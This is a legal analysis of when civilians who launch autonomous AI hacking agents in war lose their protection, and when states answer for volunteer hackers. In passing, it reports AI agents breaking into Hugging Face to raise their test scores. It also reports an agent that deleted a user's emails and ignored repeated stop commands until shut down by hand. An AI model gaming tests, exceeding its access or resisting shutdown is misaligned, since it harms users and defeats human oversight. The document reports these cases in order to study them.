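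An operation can be specific enough to count as direct participation before anybody knows exactly what it will hit, which also weakens the claim that the operation is not yet concrete at launch. According to the ICRC, loading bombs onto an aircraft for a direct attack on military objectives in an area of hostilities counts as direct participation even if the target "will be selected only during the operation". The comparison with an AI agent is imperfect, because a human crew would normally choose the aircraft's target.

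The ICRC does not count preparation for a general campaign of unspecified operations as direct participation. A volunteer who tells her agent to disrupt the company that carries supplies for State B's army has done much more than that, because she has chosen a target and a purpose and started the attack.

The integral-part rule would still be useful when several people run one agent. A volunteer who configures the agent for the attack on the freight company, or who supplies passwords stolen from the company, would lose her protection along with the person who launches the agent.

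### What she intended and what she could expect

The ICRC's test depends on likely harm and apparent purpose, so the volunteer's private motives matter little. During the consultations, an expert suggested replacing "likely" harm with "intended" harm. Schmitt records that the ICRC declined because it wanted an objective standard. However, the experts observed that when someone's intent to cause harm is objectively identifiable, harm is also objectively likely.

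Applying this standard to agents is easier than working out who made each decision. If the volunteer sends her agent against the army's freight system, disruption of that system is the expected harm, whichever weakness the agent finds. Most of the choices left to the agent are about how to cause that harm, and a hacker who attacks the system herself may not know at the outset how she will get in either.

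The standard also gives a sensible result when an agent does something its operator did not want. Suppose the volunteer asks it to collect news reports about State B's railways, and it breaks into a military network to find better data. She should keep her protection, because nobody would normally expect military harm from such a request and she did not design it to cause any.

The ICRC makes a similar exception for people who are totally unaware of their role, such as a driver who does not know he is carrying a remote-controlled bomb. The owner of a hijacked computer running somebody else's agent is in the same position.

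This defence will weaken as people learn more about how agents behave. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to improve their test scores, an operator who gives an agent hacking tools, a military subject and no limits cannot easily call an intrusion unexpected. But foreseeability alone would not remove her protection. The operation must also be designed to harm State B in support of State A, and carelessness does not meet that requirement.

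### Developers and toolmakers

A reading broad enough to cover the volunteer might also cover everyone who helped build her agent. The reading that asks whether another person must still act avoids this problem. Under it, a programmer who publishes a general hacking agent takes no direct part, because someone else must choose an enemy and launch it. An AI company that supplies the underlying model is in a similar position. The ICRC regards supplying electricity, fuel or financial services to a warring party as indirect participation, and it holds that even an indispensable contribution is not necessarily direct.

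As with malware, the answer may change if the programmer adapts the agent for a particular operation. A person who hands over an agent knowing that the recipient means to use it in an attack falls between these cases. Saito and colleagues report that the *Tallinn Manual* experts could not agree on the equivalent case for malware. The question predates AI agents, which do not make it any easier to answer.

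Schmitt's approach would expose more people to attack. He would include someone who trains others for a type of mission that is almost certain to happen soon, even if the trainer does not know when or where. He would also count some acts that strengthen one side without directly weakening the other, if they are closely linked to fairly imminent operations. Under this approach, a volunteer who prepared agents for others to use against railway systems that week could lose her protection before anyone had launched one. He would still exclude work like that in a distant ammunition factory, where the workers do not know how, where or when anyone will use their product.

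Governments that want the test to cover operators can therefore treat the launch as the direct cause and keep the rest of the ICRC's limits, without adopting Schmitt's wider version.

### Five levels of instruction

Saito and colleagues also propose a scale for "goal-specification granularity", meaning how much a person has decided when she launches an agent. The scale rates the person's instructions, not the sophistication of the system, so two people could use the same agent and be at opposite ends of it. The table applies the scale to the volunteer's attack on State B's military freight.

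| Level | What the volunteer tells the agent | What the agent chooses | Saito and colleagues' view of the causation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To run a prepared attack on one named server, with every step and the time fixed | Nothing of substance | It works |
| 2 | To attack that server with a certain type of technique | The particular technique | It works |
| 3 | To disrupt that server | The method | Contested but workable |
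| 4 | To disrupt the freight company that supplies the army | Which of the company's computers to attack, and how | Contested but workable |
| 5 | To disrupt State B's military supplies | Which organisations and computers to attack, and how | It fails |

If the test is whether another person must still act, the volunteer takes a direct part at all five levels, because she starts an operation that is likely to harm State B's army and nobody else has to act. At level 1 she is like someone who sets a timer. At level 5 she knows much less about what will happen, but military disruption is still the expected result.

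Vague instructions can make it harder to show that a launch reached the threshold of harm. Suppose she had told the agent only to cause as much trouble as possible in State B. It might attack shops, a television station or an army depot, so no one could easily say in advance that military harm was likely. She might then keep her protection because the launch did not reach the threshold, even though she caused whatever followed.

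At levels 1 to 4 of the scale, an agent that followed its instructions would have no reason to enter the hospital's booking system unless the hospital shared computers with the freight company. At level 5, it might attack the hospital as a route into a military network, although she had never mentioned the hospital. The level would therefore affect how far she could have foreseen the harm and what precautions she could be expected to take.

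Saito and colleagues appear to put their third volunteer at the wrong level of the scale. They put her at level 5, saying that she specifies only an objective and the system chooses the targets. Yet she sends the system against the network of a military logistics provider, and elsewhere they state that her instructions fix both the target organisation and the objective. The system chooses which of the provider's computers to attack, which matches their description of level 4, where the person sets the scope and the system selects targets within it.

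One could defend their choice if the provider ran a network of hundreds of separate sites, since choosing among them might be much like choosing among organisations. Their example of a level 5 instruction concerns a whole military logistics network. But the paper does not describe the provider as that large, and they acknowledge that any practical version of the scale would need rules for cases between levels.

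The slip matters because they themselves say the test remains workable at level 4. Their objection that the operation is not concrete therefore does not defeat the test in their main example. Their only remaining objection is that there are no other human contributors, which matters only if the launch does not cause the harm directly.

The scale also leaves out everything the person does after the launch. A volunteer might give a level 5 instruction and then approve every break-in, or give a level 3 instruction and never look again. The paper treats approval separately and warns that it will become a weaker safeguard as agents get better at framing the options they present. A complete account of the volunteer's part in an operation would need to cover both the level of her instruction and her approvals.

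State B would have trouble using the scale to decide whether it may attack the volunteer, because it might trace an intrusion to her agent without ever seeing what she typed. If her protection depended on the wording of her instructions, and any doubt counted in her favour, State B could almost never establish that she had lost it. Establishing that she launched an agent against a military system would be easier, though still difficult.

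Saito and colleagues suggest that cloud platforms could classify each agent's instructions when a customer launches it and record the result, which might help investigators after an attack. They concede that this would miss volunteers who run agents on their own computers, the people their argument is mainly about. Companies would also have little commercial reason to keep such records, and a careful user could hide a broad goal by splitting it into narrow requests.

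### How long she can be attacked

Saito and colleagues argue that the time limit on a civilian's loss of protection does not work for autonomous agents, because the system generates the hostile acts and no human conduct continues after the launch. This problem largely disappears if the launch itself is the act of direct participation, since the civilian then loses protection during the launch and the preparations closely tied to it.

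Operations that take effect later raise a harder question. Greipl and colleagues report general agreement that a civilian may lose her protection when she initiates a time-delayed cyber operation, though many would limit the loss to the time when she controls its deployment or effects. They do not discuss agents that choose their own steps, but their report suggests that experts have no difficulty treating a delayed operation as direct participation.

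Suppose the volunteer's agent works against the freight system for five days. If she cannot communicate with it after the launch, her control ends almost at once. State B could attack her while she made the final preparations and started the agent, but not during the following days, even as its supplies failed to arrive. If she can recall the agent, her control lasts all five days, and State B might claim a right to attack her while she sleeps on the third night.

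A volunteer who cannot recall her agent regains her protection from attack within minutes, while one who keeps a way to stop it if it goes wrong could be a target for much longer. This gives volunteers a reason to choose the more dangerous design.

There is a reason for a civilian to regain protection after launching an agent she cannot recall. The law allows attacks on civilian participants because of military necessity, and killing her would not stop the agent. A person who lays a mine and goes home is in much the same position. He regains his protection once he has separated himself from the operation, although the mine remains in the ground.

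Treating the volunteer as a target for as long as she could recall the agent is harder to justify, because killing her might remove the only person able to stop it. She is also not obviously taking part in hostilities while she sleeps, and the ICRC limits participation to specific hostile acts. It is better to treat her control over the agent as the outer limit of the period in which she could be targeted. Within that period, she would lose her protection during the launch, and again when she gave the agent new instructions, approved a step or actively supervised the attack. Merely being able to send a stop command would not be enough.

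Under this approach, an operator would not be open to attack for months just because her agent ran for months. State B could rarely catch her while she was directing the agent, but that is already true of volunteers who do their own hacking.

Operators may also have less control over an agent than they seem to. Saito and colleagues describe an incident in February 2026 in which a user asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions without acting on them. When the agent condensed its working record, it lost that restriction and began deleting emails. It kept deleting them despite repeated commands to stop, until the user shut down the process by hand. A volunteer with a similar agent on a distant server might wrongly believe that she could recall it. State B would know even less about whether she could.

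### Could the AI itself be a participant?

Grimal and Pollard ask whether a machine could take a direct part in hostilities. Under current law it cannot, because it is an object. Their proposal covers robots that act independently and expressly excludes software and other systems without a body. They would first ask whether a robot, apart from its appearance, behaves indistinguishably from a human. If it does, soldiers would apply the same kind of test to it as to a civilian.

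They apply the idea to several machines. A driverless truck does not qualify because it does not act independently enough. A care robot that carries its patient out of a damaged house and injures approaching soldiers does qualify, though it is less clear whether it acts in support of a side. A household assistant also qualifies when it overhears its owners' sympathy for an armed group and secretly helps the group by redirecting weapons shipments and interfering with driverless cars. The assistant is the closest to a volunteer's agent, since it does its damage through networks and nobody has ordered it to.

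They want to make dangerous machines easier to attack. They worry that the ICRC's presumption of protection would otherwise give a robot more protection than a human soldier, whom the enemy may attack at any time. In their view, soldiers should not have to risk their lives because they are unsure whether a machine is still fighting.

Treating the machine as a civilian is a poor way to address this understandable concern. The enemy may already attack an object that qualifies as a military objective, without having to find that the object is taking part in hostilities. Applying the test for people to machines would bring in limits that exist to protect human life, including the rule that civilians regain protection between hostile acts. Grimal and Pollard even consider whether a captured machine might need the rights of a prisoner of war, such as protection against medical experiments.

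Saito and colleagues say that the integral-part rule cannot apply to the volunteer because her agent is not a participant. If the law recognised the agent as one, as proposed, she would have a fellow participant, and her launch could become part of a coordinated operation. Giving the agent its own status would therefore make it easier to attack her. This change is unnecessary if the launch is already direct participation.

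### Attacking the machine instead

State B may be able to lawfully attack the volunteer's equipment even when it cannot lawfully attack her. Her laptop is a military objective, on the same terms as the freight system, while an agent running on it disrupts the army's supplies and switching off the laptop would stop the disruption. An agent that disrupts only the hospital's bookings does not make the laptop a military objective, because that disruption makes no contribution to military action.

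The ICRC makes the same distinction between people and equipment in its example of a civilian driving ammunition from a factory to a port. The truck is a lawful target, but the driver takes no direct part in hostilities. Anyone attacking the truck must count his probable death when judging whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If Saito and colleagues were right that the volunteer keeps her protection, she would be in the same position as the driver. State B could disable her laptop remotely, but firing a missile into her home to destroy the laptop would almost certainly be excessive, especially with her family there.

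The argument over her own status therefore matters less in practice than it might seem. State B's main military interest is in stopping the agent, and it can often lawfully act against the agent without deciding whether she is a participant.

If the volunteer runs the agent on a rented server, that server is more likely to be a military objective than her laptop. The laptop qualifies only if she uses it to direct the agent or if disabling it would help to stop the attack. Other customers may be using the same server. Greipl and colleagues warn that technology companies' assets can become military objectives, and advise companies to separate the parts that militaries use from those that serve civilians. That advice is hard to follow when a volunteer rents a server under a false name and the company does not know it is serving one side of a war.

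Many agents also depend on an AI model running in a company's data centre, where it may serve millions of other people. The data centre may contribute to the volunteer's attack, but destroying it to stop one agent would cause civilian harm far out of proportion to the advantage. Asking the company to close her account would also stop the agent, if the company agreed. If the server or data centre were in State C, which is outside the war, State B would face the same limits on using force as it would against a volunteer living there.

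Destroying one computer may also offer no definite military advantage if the agent has copied itself to several servers or the volunteer can restart it elsewhere within minutes. That computer would then not be a lawful target, even though the agent was still running on it. State B would have to find the other copies or block the agent at the edge of its own networks, which it may lawfully do whatever the volunteer's legal status.

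## When a state is responsible for volunteer hackers

International law does not normally treat the conduct of private people as the act of their state. Mačák, in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission’s Articles on State Responsibility*, traces this to the assumption that an act can be attributed to a person, including a state, only if that person willed it. By default, therefore, State A is not responsible for its volunteer's hacking. To hold it responsible, State B must show that her conduct falls within one of the exceptions in the Articles on State Responsibility. She may be an organ of State A (Article 4), hold public powers under its law (Article 5), or act on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). State A may also later adopt her conduct as its own (Article 11).

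### State organs and public powers

Article 4 covers everyone who is part of the state, from ministers to members of a military cyber unit. A state is responsible for their official acts even when they exceed their authority. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a military officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without permission. The state would not be responsible under Article 4 if the officer hacked purely for private gain. In wartime the rule for soldiers is at least as strict. The International Law Commission cites Additional Protocol I, which makes a warring state responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces.

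Under Article 4, a group that depends completely on the state and has no real autonomy counts as a state organ, regardless of its status under national law. One example is a team of officials and private security specialists that a government assembles for a cyber emergency and controls completely. Volunteer groups rarely come close to this level of dependence, because they have their own equipment and could carry on without the government.

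If volunteers formally join a state's military, the state is responsible for what they do as part of it. Chatham House cites a European Court of Human Rights ruling that armed separatists in eastern Ukraine became Russian state organs once they were part of the Russian military hierarchy.

Article 5 covers people and companies outside the state whom its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security company that defends national networks under contract or an internet provider that must carry out surveillance for the government. A volunteer who follows a ministry's online channel has no such powers, and a minister's thanks do not confer them, though a statute might. If Ukraine adopts its draft law on Cyber Forces, the official operations of its "cyber reservists" would probably be Ukraine's own acts under Article 4 or 5, even if the reservists kept their civilian status.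 Attributing an operation to Ukraine would then not require proof of who ordered it.

### Conduct a state adopts as its own

Article 11 applies when a state had no part in an act but later "acknowledges and adopts" it. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran.

On 4 November 1979, militants overran the embassy and took its staff hostage. Three days earlier Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's religious leader, had urged students to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel. On the evening of the seizure he reportedly telephoned the militants to congratulate them. The Court held that neither the message nor the call made the seizure Iran's act. The message was too general to authorise that specific operation, and the militants reportedly claimed credit for the plan. The later congratulations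 did not change the fact that they had acted independently. At this stage Iran was responsible only for its own failure to protect the embassy.

On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former shah and returned his property to Iran. Other Iranian authorities followed and endorsed this policy. The Court held that this approval and the decision to prolong the occupation made the occupation an act of Iran and the militants its agents.

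This reasoning is hard to apply to most volunteer hacking. A DDoS attack is often over within hours, before a minister's praise could prolong it. Chen and colleagues read Article 11 as working retroactively, which would cover an attack that had already ended. But they also require the highest level of government to identify the conduct and assume responsibility for it, clearly and explicitly. A government that uses volunteers for deniability has no reason to do that. In 2017 President Putin discussed the "theoretical possibility" that patriotic hackers had interfered in American elections, and Chatham House thinks such remarks would be unlikely to meet the test on their own.

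A longer operation gives a state more opportunity to adopt it. The *Tallinn Manual* suggests that a state may do so by using its own cyber capabilities to shield a private operation from attempts to stop it. State A would go well beyond expressing approval if the volunteer's agent disrupted State B's freight for five days and State A's military blocked State B's efforts to shut the agent down.

### Effective and overall control

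Most disputes about volunteers depend on Article 8, and three judgments are central to the debate over how much control it requires. The first concerned the war in Nicaragua in the 1980s, in which the United States backed the contras, irregular forces fighting the Nicaraguan government. A United Nations collection of rulings on the Articles records that the United States financed, organised, trained, supplied and equipped them, and helped them select targets. Nicaragua argued that this support made the United States responsible for their violations of IHL.

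In 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected Nicaragua's claim that the United States was responsible for violations committed by the contras. It found that the contras could have committed them without American control, even though they depended heavily on American support. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including its support for the contras.

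*Tadić* (1999) was a criminal case at the Yugoslavia tribunal against an individual, the Bosnian Serb Duško Tadić. The appeals judges had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. They held that "overall control" of those forces was enough. A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it finances and equips the group and also helps plan and supervise its operations, even if it does not order each one. The judges found that Yugoslavia had such control. They reasoned that a state should not be able to act through an organised group and then disown it by pointing to the lack of specific instructions.

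In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, Bosnia sued Serbia and Montenegro over atrocities that included the 1995 Srebrenica massacres. The International Court of Justice returned to the effective control test in its 2007 judgment. Bosnia argued that because genocide consists of many acts spread over time and place, the Court should look at control over the whole campaign. The Court disagreed and required proof that the state had given instructions for, or had effective control over, each operation in which violations occurred. It found neither at Srebrenica and did not attribute the massacres to Serbia.

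Both courts therefore considered the Bosnian Serb army and its backers in Belgrade, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether the army's conduct was attributable to those backers. The comparison is imperfect because the judgments concern different stages of the war. Mačák also stresses that the tribunal was classifying a conflict, while the Court was assigning responsibility.

The two tests can just as easily give different results for hacking. Suppose State A pays and trains an organised group of hackers, who have commanders and enforce rules, and meets them every month to plan a campaign against State B's transport. One team uses the same tools to wipe a hospital's records, an attack State A had not discussed with anyone. Under overall control, the wiping is State A's act because State A helps to run the group. Under effective control it is not, unless State A controlled the operation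 that included the attack on the hospital. Mačák gives a similar example in which a state gives its own malware to a group and coordinates the choice of targets. He thinks this would probably satisfy overall control but not effective control.

Effective control better reflects current law. Chen and colleagues call it the majority position and cite support for it in cyber operations from the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland. The ICRC and the International Criminal Court favour overall control for organised armed groups, and Chatham House says that overall control is generally considered sufficient where IHL is concerned. Mačák counters that the tribunal in *Tadić* did not need to decide when a state is responsible, because IHL determines whether a war is international.

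That explains why *Tadić* does not settle the matter, but the tribunal's worry that governments could use the absence of orders to avoid responsibility remains. Mačák replies that a looser test would also make it easier to accuse a rival falsely, and that such accusations could escalate a conflict. This risk is serious in cyberspace, where the evidence is often poor, but less so when a government's support for a group is proven and only its orders are missing.

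The Chinese and European scholars wrote their report's text on Article 8 jointly and record no disagreement about it. They say overall control might one day become a special rule for cyber operations, if enough states adopted it in practice and regarded it as law, but has not yet. Their disagreements are about evidence. The Chinese team, for instance, wants a minimum standard of proof before a state takes countermeasures, while the European team says international law sets none outside the courts and leaves the responding state with the risk of a mistake. The scholars do not speak for their governments, but their agreement suggests that the level of control is not the main issue dividing lawyers on the two sides.

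The choice of test matters less for most volunteers than the debate suggests, because overall control applies only to organised groups. Anonymous, or the public subscribers to a Telegram channel, would fail that test because they lack structure. Chatham House notes that the tests date from when proxies relied on states for guns and tanks, whereas hackers can buy tools cheaply. Critics use this to argue for a looser standard. This independence also makes overall control harder to prove, since volunteers who need no equipment from a state have less reason to accept its supervision.

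### Are instructions, direction and control separate tests?

Article 8 covers people acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. Many lawyers treat direction and control as a single test, as James Crawford, who oversaw the final drafting of the Articles, generally did. Antonio Cassese, one of the *Tadić* appeal judges, instead grouped direction with instructions. Mačák argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate tests and that meeting any one is enough.

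His evidence is partly historical. A 1974 draft covered only people "acting on behalf of" a state. Crawford's 1998 proposal referred to instructions, or "direction and control". The drafting committee changed "and" to "or" because it did not want to require both. The Commission's commentary, reprinted in the United Nations volume, also calls the three terms "disjunctive". This is good evidence that a state can be responsible for an operation without both directing and controlling it, but weaker evidence that the drafters gave each word a distinct meaning, since the commentary discusses direction and control together and defines neither.

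In Mačák's account, an instruction is a request for a particular act, which the private person accepts and performs for the state. Direction is a continuing relationship in which the state leads and the private person follows, even if the state does not expressly order each act. Control is the power to determine how an operation begins, proceeds and ends.

Mačák suggests that threats or inducements can show that a state is directing someone. His example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Reports suggest that separate teams, some with links to cybercrime, wrote parts of it without knowing the whole plan. If a state hired and guided them over a long period, Mačák would say that the state directed them. The authority he cites for threats and inducements is a World Trade Organization ruling on subsidies, which is a weak basis for a rule about war.

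A state that gives lawful instructions is generally not responsible for conduct that clearly goes beyond them, but a state in effective control of an operation may be responsible even if the people it controls ignore particular instructions. If State A only asked the volunteer to disrupt the freight system, its responsibility for what happened to the hospital could depend on whether it had effective control of the operation.

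### From praise to orders

The table applies these tests to State A's ministry, assuming volunteers then carry out an attack that IHL forbids. The last column matters only if the volunteers form an organised group and a court accepts the overall control test.

| What the ministry does | Instructions | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the attack afterwards | No | No | No |
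| Calls on patriots to hack State B | No | No | No |
| Supplies tools for volunteers to use as they like | No | No | No, unless it also helps to plan operations |
| Posts a list of targets | Disputed | No | Yes, if it also supports the group and helps to plan operations |
| Orders a named operation | Yes | Only if it also controls how the operation runs | Not needed |

Praise and general calls to act are the easy cases because the Tehran judgment dealt with both. Mačák applies the same reasoning to the 2007 attacks on Estonia. Even if Russian agents incited patriotic hackers in chatrooms, as some people suspected, Russia would be responsible for what its agents wrote but not for the attacks that followed.

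Rodenhäuser says that a state does not become responsible for volunteers' hacking by giving them malware to use at their own discretion. The same is true of money, since the United States did not become responsible for the contras' violations by funding them. The result changes if the state also assigns a task. If a ministry builds malware for one company's network and asks volunteers to use it there, it is closer to ordering the hack than to just supplying a tool.

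None of this makes the ministry's own behaviour lawful, since encouraging volunteers to attack civilian objects is itself a breach of IHL.

An order to carry out a specific operation is enough to make a state responsible, even if the person who receives it is a volunteer. Mačák gives the example of a state that instructs a university's IT department to launch a DDoS attack on a designated target. The order need not specify every detail, and a state that gives deliberately vague instructions risks that someone will interpret them in a way that makes it responsible.

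### Target lists

The hardest case lies between a general call and an order, such as when a ministry posts twenty internet addresses on a public channel. This is much more specific than what Khomeini said, but it does not tell any particular person to do anything.

Rodenhäuser thinks a state would "likely" be responsible if its army or intelligence services instructed volunteers to launch DDoS attacks on a specific set of targets. This includes instigating the attacks as well as ordering them. But he finds that encouraging people to form loose groups that coordinate through messaging apps would satisfy neither control test. These findings are consistent because a state can ask a group to do something specific without controlling it.

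Chatham House appears to disagree, saying that "merely suggesting operational targets" does not meet the threshold of Article 8. But it says this while discussing effective control, and the *Nicaragua* judgment, which found that help with choosing targets was not enough, was also about control. The dispute is therefore partly about which test applies to a target list and partly about when a suggestion becomes an instruction.

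Rodenhäuser has good support for treating some lists as instructions. The Commission's commentary describes states "recruiting or instigating" private people as auxiliaries, including people they have not specifically commissioned. Chen and colleagues accept that a request can be an instruction without being very detailed. The *Tallinn Manual* experts concluded that when a state with no cyber defence organisation calls on volunteers during a massive attack, the volunteers act on its instructions while they help.

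The main objection to holding the state responsible is that a volunteer can ignore a public list without consequence. Mačák requires the volunteer to be subordinate to the state when the state decides on the act, and he excludes a "rallying call" to unspecified patriotic hackers. Yet he also says that accepting instructions and acting on them can be enough to show subordination. A contractor may also turn down a job, but one who accepts it is working for the client. The state's responsibility therefore depends on whether the volunteer attacked the target because the ministry asked her to.

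*Nicaragua* is also a weaker precedent for target lists than it first appears. The contras' violations were mostly abuses of people during operations, and helping to choose a military target does not amount to ordering those abuses. But if a ministry lists a hospital as a target and volunteers attack it, the attack the ministry called for is itself the violation.

The better view is that a list counts as an instruction when it names the target and asks readers to attack it, especially if it also sets a time or a method. A standing directory of State B's banks that makes no such request is only a suggestion. On this view, if the ministry posted the freight system as a target and asked readers to disrupt it, and the volunteer launched her agent in response, State A would be responsible for that attack. If the ministry never mentioned the hospital, the post alone would not make the hospital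 attack State A's act.

This view must still satisfy the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, which requires instructions for each operation. A dated post about one target can meet that requirement, but a post inviting attacks on "enemy infrastructure" for the rest of the war probably cannot. No international court has ruled on a target list addressed to volunteer hackers, so a government that posts one cannot be sure that a court would treat it as only a suggestion.

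### The IT Army of Ukraine

Ukraine's creation of the IT Army does not by itself make the group's attacks acts of the Ukrainian state. Similarly, under the Commission's commentary, a state is not responsible for everything a company does merely because it set the company up. Fedorov's announcement was a recruitment call, and on its own it would count as a general appeal.

The target posts on the group's channel are more important, because officials reportedly supplied some of the targets. The resulting DDoS attacks would probably be attributable to Ukraine under the instructions test if an official posted a named target with a request to attack it, but not if a volunteer organiser chose the target without the ministry. Attribution is harder to judge for officials who joined the organisers, because they could have chosen a target either as part of their job or in a private capacity.

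A court would therefore have to examine each attack separately. It would need to know who selected the target and in what capacity, what the post asked for, and whether the attackers were responding to it. A conclusion about an attack in February 2022, when the ministry's role was most visible, might not apply to one two years later.

Overall control could cover the organisers and their core team if the ministry both supported them and helped plan their campaigns. It would be a poor fit for the thousands who ran the tools at home, because nobody could discipline them. The in-house team that Soesanto described would fall under Article 4 if he was right about who staffed it.

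### NoName057(16)

Russia's responsibility for NoName depends on whether, as alleged, employees of CISM, the organisation created on Putin's orders, helped to run the group. The United States calls NoName a "state-sanctioned project", but "sanctioned" can mean only that Russia permitted it. Neither permission nor Russian money would be enough to make the state responsible.

If CISM is an organ of the Russian state and its employees ran NoName as part of their work, their actions were Russia's own. If it is a separate body, its creation by presidential order is not enough to make Russia responsible. Article 5 would require a Russian law giving CISM governmental authority and proof that it was exercising that authority when it ran NoName. Running NoName is hard to connect with CISM's official task of monitoring internet safety for young people. Otherwise, someone would have to show that a Russian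 agency instructed, directed or controlled CISM's work on the group.

If NoName's administrators acted for Russia, attributing the volunteers' attacks to the state would be easier than with the IT Army, because NoName's volunteers never choose a victim. There would be little need to ask whether each volunteer had received an instruction, since the attack would be the administrators' own operation, carried out with other people's computers.

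The case would therefore depend on different evidence from the evidence about Ukraine. Proof that CISM's managers assigned the work, or that a ministry approved the target lists, would matter more than anything the volunteers said or did.

The allegations about CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn are more direct, because the person who allegedly told its leaders what kinds of victims to attack was linked to the GRU, a state organ. If that person named only categories of victims, they probably did not have effective control of any particular intrusion. The message might still have been an instruction if it told the group to attack such victims, though the requirement that instructions be given for each operation would count against this.

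Even if Russia were found to have run NoName, the group's attacks on European countries that are not at war with Russia might not count as wrongful acts by Russia. IHL does not govern most of those attacks, so a victim state would have to rely on peacetime rules such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. Manipulating a vote could break that ban, but NoName's attacks on Danish websites before the 2025 local elections did not affect the voting. According to Chatham House, as of March 2026 states had publicly blamed other states for many cyber operations but had never explicitly called one a violation of international law.

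## When a state is responsible for what an AI agent does

If the volunteer hacks the freight system by hand, State B only has to attribute her conduct to State A. If she launches an AI agent to do the hacking, State B also has to attribute the agent's acts to her. Either attribution can fail on its own. She may have launched the agent on her own initiative, in which case its acts were her conduct but not State A's. Or the ministry may have ordered the launch, but State A may argue that the agent's later acts were nobody's conduct.

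Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers only the relationship between the state and the volunteer, and "control" in that article means a state's control over people. Lawyers who worry that nobody controls an autonomous system are usually talking about the relationship between the operator and her AI agent.

### Whether an agent's acts are its operator's conduct

Article 8 applies to the conduct of a "person or group of persons". The International Law Commission explained that this wording covers groups that act together but have no legal personality. The Commission had people in mind, so an AI agent does not count as a person or group that the ministry instructs. It wrote elsewhere that an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*,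 reads the Articles as a whole in this way, since even the companies and other entities they mention consist of people. An agent's acts can therefore become State A's only through something a person did.

Many lawyers regard an AI agent as a tool, so they see no difficulty in attributing its acts to a state. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, argue that autonomy does not change the rule on state organs or Article 8, because neither depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre, finds that the core legal issues are the same as for other cyber operations, although autonomy makes unintended effects more likely.

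Boutin sets out the argument against this view. A state is responsible only if human conduct caused or contributed to the breach. If a machine runs largely by itself, and nothing the operator does or fails to do affects the result, then arguably her conduct did not cause the breach and there is nothing to attribute to the state. The same argument covers an operator who formally supervises a system but cannot really influence it, because it works too fast or because she has come to accept whatever it recommends. A volunteer who approves two hundred steps an hour without reading them is in roughly that position.

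Boutin holds that human choices always lie behind the harm, even if they are not the direct operator's, so there can still be a basis for responsibility. This reasoning works well for an army, because the officers who ordered, tested and bought the system also belong to the state. It helps much less with a volunteer, because the company that trained her agent's model and the programmers who wrote its software usually have no connection with State A. Unless the ministry built or configured the agent, her decision to launch it is the only human conduct that can link its acts to the state.

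A civilian's decision to launch an AI agent should be enough to cover whatever the agent does in pursuit of the goal she gave it. She chose the goal and started the attack, which would not have happened without her. The argument from autonomy is more persuasive for a technician monitoring a system that somebody else launched.

If losing control of an agent broke the legal connection between its acts and the state, operators would also have a reason not to control their agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, records this worry about private liability in domestic law. A government that wanted deniability could recruit volunteers who leave their agents unattended.

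The argument from autonomy is stronger when the agent does something its operator neither wanted nor expected. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction for domestic regulation. It finds no difficulty when an AI does what its user wanted and expected, but finds a problem when the AI autonomously does something undesired and unexpected. This distinction is also useful for state responsibility.

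### When the ministry orders the launch

Suppose the ministry asks the volunteer to send an agent against the freight system that night, and she does. She has acted on State A's instructions, and the agent has done what she launched it to do. The disruption is therefore State A's act, even though the agent, not the volunteer, found the weakness and wrote the code. State B would still have to show that the disruption broke a rule of international law.

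The result is the same if the ministry asked her only to disrupt the system and she decided to use an agent. Mačák requires only that the main elements of the act be traceable to the instructing state, and the method usually isn't one of them.

Responsibility is harder to determine when the goal is broad. Suppose the ministry asks her to disrupt State B's military supplies, and the agent picks a civilian port that handles some army cargo and that nobody at the ministry has ever thought about. The attack is probably State A's act, even though State A would say it never authorised it, because the request left the choice of target open and the port fits the request. The request would be a much weaker basis for holding State A responsible if the agent attacked a television station that it had wrongly connected with the army.

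The *Bosnian Genocide* judgment requires instructions for each operation in which a violation occurs. A request for one night's work clearly meets this requirement. If the agent keeps running for a year and attacks forty companies, it is doubtful whether that one request still covers the fortieth attack. The Commission did not say how long one operation can last, and it had little reason to, because people normally stop when their mission ends.

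State A's responsibility is easier to establish here through instructions than through control. If the volunteer leaves the agent unattended, the ministry can decide when the operation starts, but neither she nor the ministry steers it after that. Greater autonomy therefore makes effective control harder to prove but does not weaken a case based on instructions.

### When the agent reads the ministry's channel itself

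The volunteer might connect her agent to the ministry's channel in March and tell it to attack whatever the ministry asks readers to attack. In May the ministry posts the freight system's address and asks readers to disrupt it. The agent starts within seconds, while the volunteer is asleep, and she never sees the post.

State A could argue that no person acted on its instructions, because the volunteer made her only decision two months before its request in May. It is also odd to call her subordinate to the state, as Mačák requires, when she is asleep and the ministry does not know she exists.

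But she accepted the instructions in advance, and more completely than a volunteer who reads each post and picks the targets. The main reason to doubt that a public target list is an instruction is that readers are free to ignore it, and she has given up that freedom. The better view is that the attack is State A's act if the post would have been an instruction to a human reader. State A made the same request in both cases, and her use of an agent should not reduce its responsibility.

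An agent may also attack things that nobody asked it to attack. If the ministry posts a news item about a hospital treating wounded soldiers, a person would probably see no request in it, but an agent that treats the channel as a target list might attack the hospital. The agent's mistake does not make the news item an instruction. State A also would not have instructed anyone if an impostor had broken into the channel and posted a false target.

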